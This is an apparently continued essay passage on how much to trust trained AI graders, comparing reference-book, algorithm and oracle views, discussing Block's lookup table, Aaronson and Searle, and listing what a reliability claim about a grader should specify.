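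Others would call the weights a store of answers, more like a reference book than a procedure. Their reasons are that a weight file is finite, that it often yields a verdict with no derivation, and that graders that disagree with a reference answer tend to do so where their own knowledge is strong. On this view, the useful questions are who supplied the contents, when, and how often the relevant facts appeared. It predicts failures on rare facts better than any running-time bound does. But it doesn't explain how a grader can be right about questions whose answers nobody stored, as the modular-addition network was on most of its inputs and the chess network was on nearly all its test puzzles.

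An auditor who cannot look inside the grader may treat it as an oracle of unknown reliability. Theorems that use an oracle assume nothing about how it works, but they normally assume that its answers are right. Without that guarantee, the auditor has to check each verdict where possible and otherwise judge it by the grader's record on similar questions. Program checkers and YP fit this approach. However, it can discard evidence about how the grader works. Someone who knows that a network adds numbers by trigonometry, and has confirmed this by altering the network's computation, has better reason to trust its next sum than someone who knows only that its past sums were right.

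The oracle view is the safest default for deciding whether to accept a particular verdict, because it assumes the least. The algorithm view is better for comparing how much computation graders need, and the reference-book view is better for guessing where an unexamined grader will fail. The last two views differ on what a correct verdict without support shows. On the reference-book view, the verdict may only repeat what somebody once wrote, so a hundred graders trained on the same text provide little more evidence than one. On the algorithm view, the verdict can be the result of a fresh computation, and agreement between graders that use different methods is stronger evidence.

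### Whether a table understands

An argument by the philosopher Ned Block seems to support the reference-book view. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person, but it would only be looking up replies. Block concluded that the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers. If he was right, good behaviour, including a grader's perfect record of verdicts, does not prove understanding.

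Aaronson uses a similar table to argue that anyone who claims no computer could pass the Turing test has to argue about resources, not just computability. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging, by a generous estimate, at most $10^{20}$ bits. A table of all such conversations is finite, so some program computes the replies. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but nobody can prove that a much smaller program could not do the same job.

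The size of the table also suggests an answer to Block. John Searle's Chinese Room argument likewise holds that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. Critics of Searle have replied that such arguments lead us to picture something like the giant table, whereas a program compact enough to exist would need representations of abstract concepts and some capacity for reasoning to produce the same replies. Aaronson calls this reply "extremely interesting" because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential size matter to metaphysics, but he is reluctant to take a position. According to *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a lookup table shows only that enough memory can reduce inference to a minimum.

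For graders, the reply is partly correct. The counting argument rules out a complete table for long, varied questions, so a grader that does well on them relies on some structure in the subject or in the questions people ask. But the grader's small size does not show what that structure is. A network can do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics much smaller than a table of sums, yet few people would call that understanding addition.

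A grader can also be guaranteed correct without understanding its subject. If somebody could verify every entry in Block's table, the table would grade every question it covers perfectly, however little intelligence it had. Understanding alone would not guarantee correct grades, since even experts make mistakes.

On Aaronson's account, knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having an internal algorithm that answers a large family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can know how to confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1591$ without knowing how to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Saying that a grader "knows number theory" therefore means little without specifying the family of questions and the form in which they are asked.

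### What to state about a grader

A guarantee about a trained grader should first specify the input sizes it covers, since a record on short answers is weak evidence about long ones. The primality test with nine fixed bases is a good example, because its guarantee covers every odd number below a known, exact bound. Few claims about trained graders can be so exact, but they can include the lengths of the longest question and answer tested.

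An error rate should also come with a description of the distribution it was measured on, including where the questions came from, who wrote the answers, and whether the writers could consult the grader first. As the searching answerer shows, a 1% error rate on first attempts can become 95% after 300 attempts. The rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones should be reported separately, since a grader that rejects everything has a low overall error rate if most of the answers are wrong.

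The source of the labels determines what the error rate measures. If the labels came from another model, the error rate measures how often the grader disagrees with that model, and it misses any mistakes the two share. If the labels came from experts, it helps to know how often the experts disagreed with one another.

Developers replace models, sometimes under the same name, so a claim about a trained grader should identify the exact weights, the instructions and any tools. New weights are a new advice string, and test results from the old weights are at best indirect evidence about them.

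Finally, the claim should identify which verdicts come with certificates and which program checks those certificates. The grader's error rate on these verdicts hardly matters to someone who runs the check.

A statement that meets these requirements could be as short as this: "We tested the weights released on 1 March, without tools, on 3,000 answers of up to 500 words. We drew the answers at random from students' first attempts in February, and the students had no access to the grader. Two examiners labelled each answer before seeing the grader's verdict and agreed on 97% of them. The grader accepted 12 of 1,500 wrong answers and rejected 30 of 1,500 right ones. When it accepts a numerical answer, it also returns a calculation, which a separate program verifies. It gives no evidence for its other verdicts."
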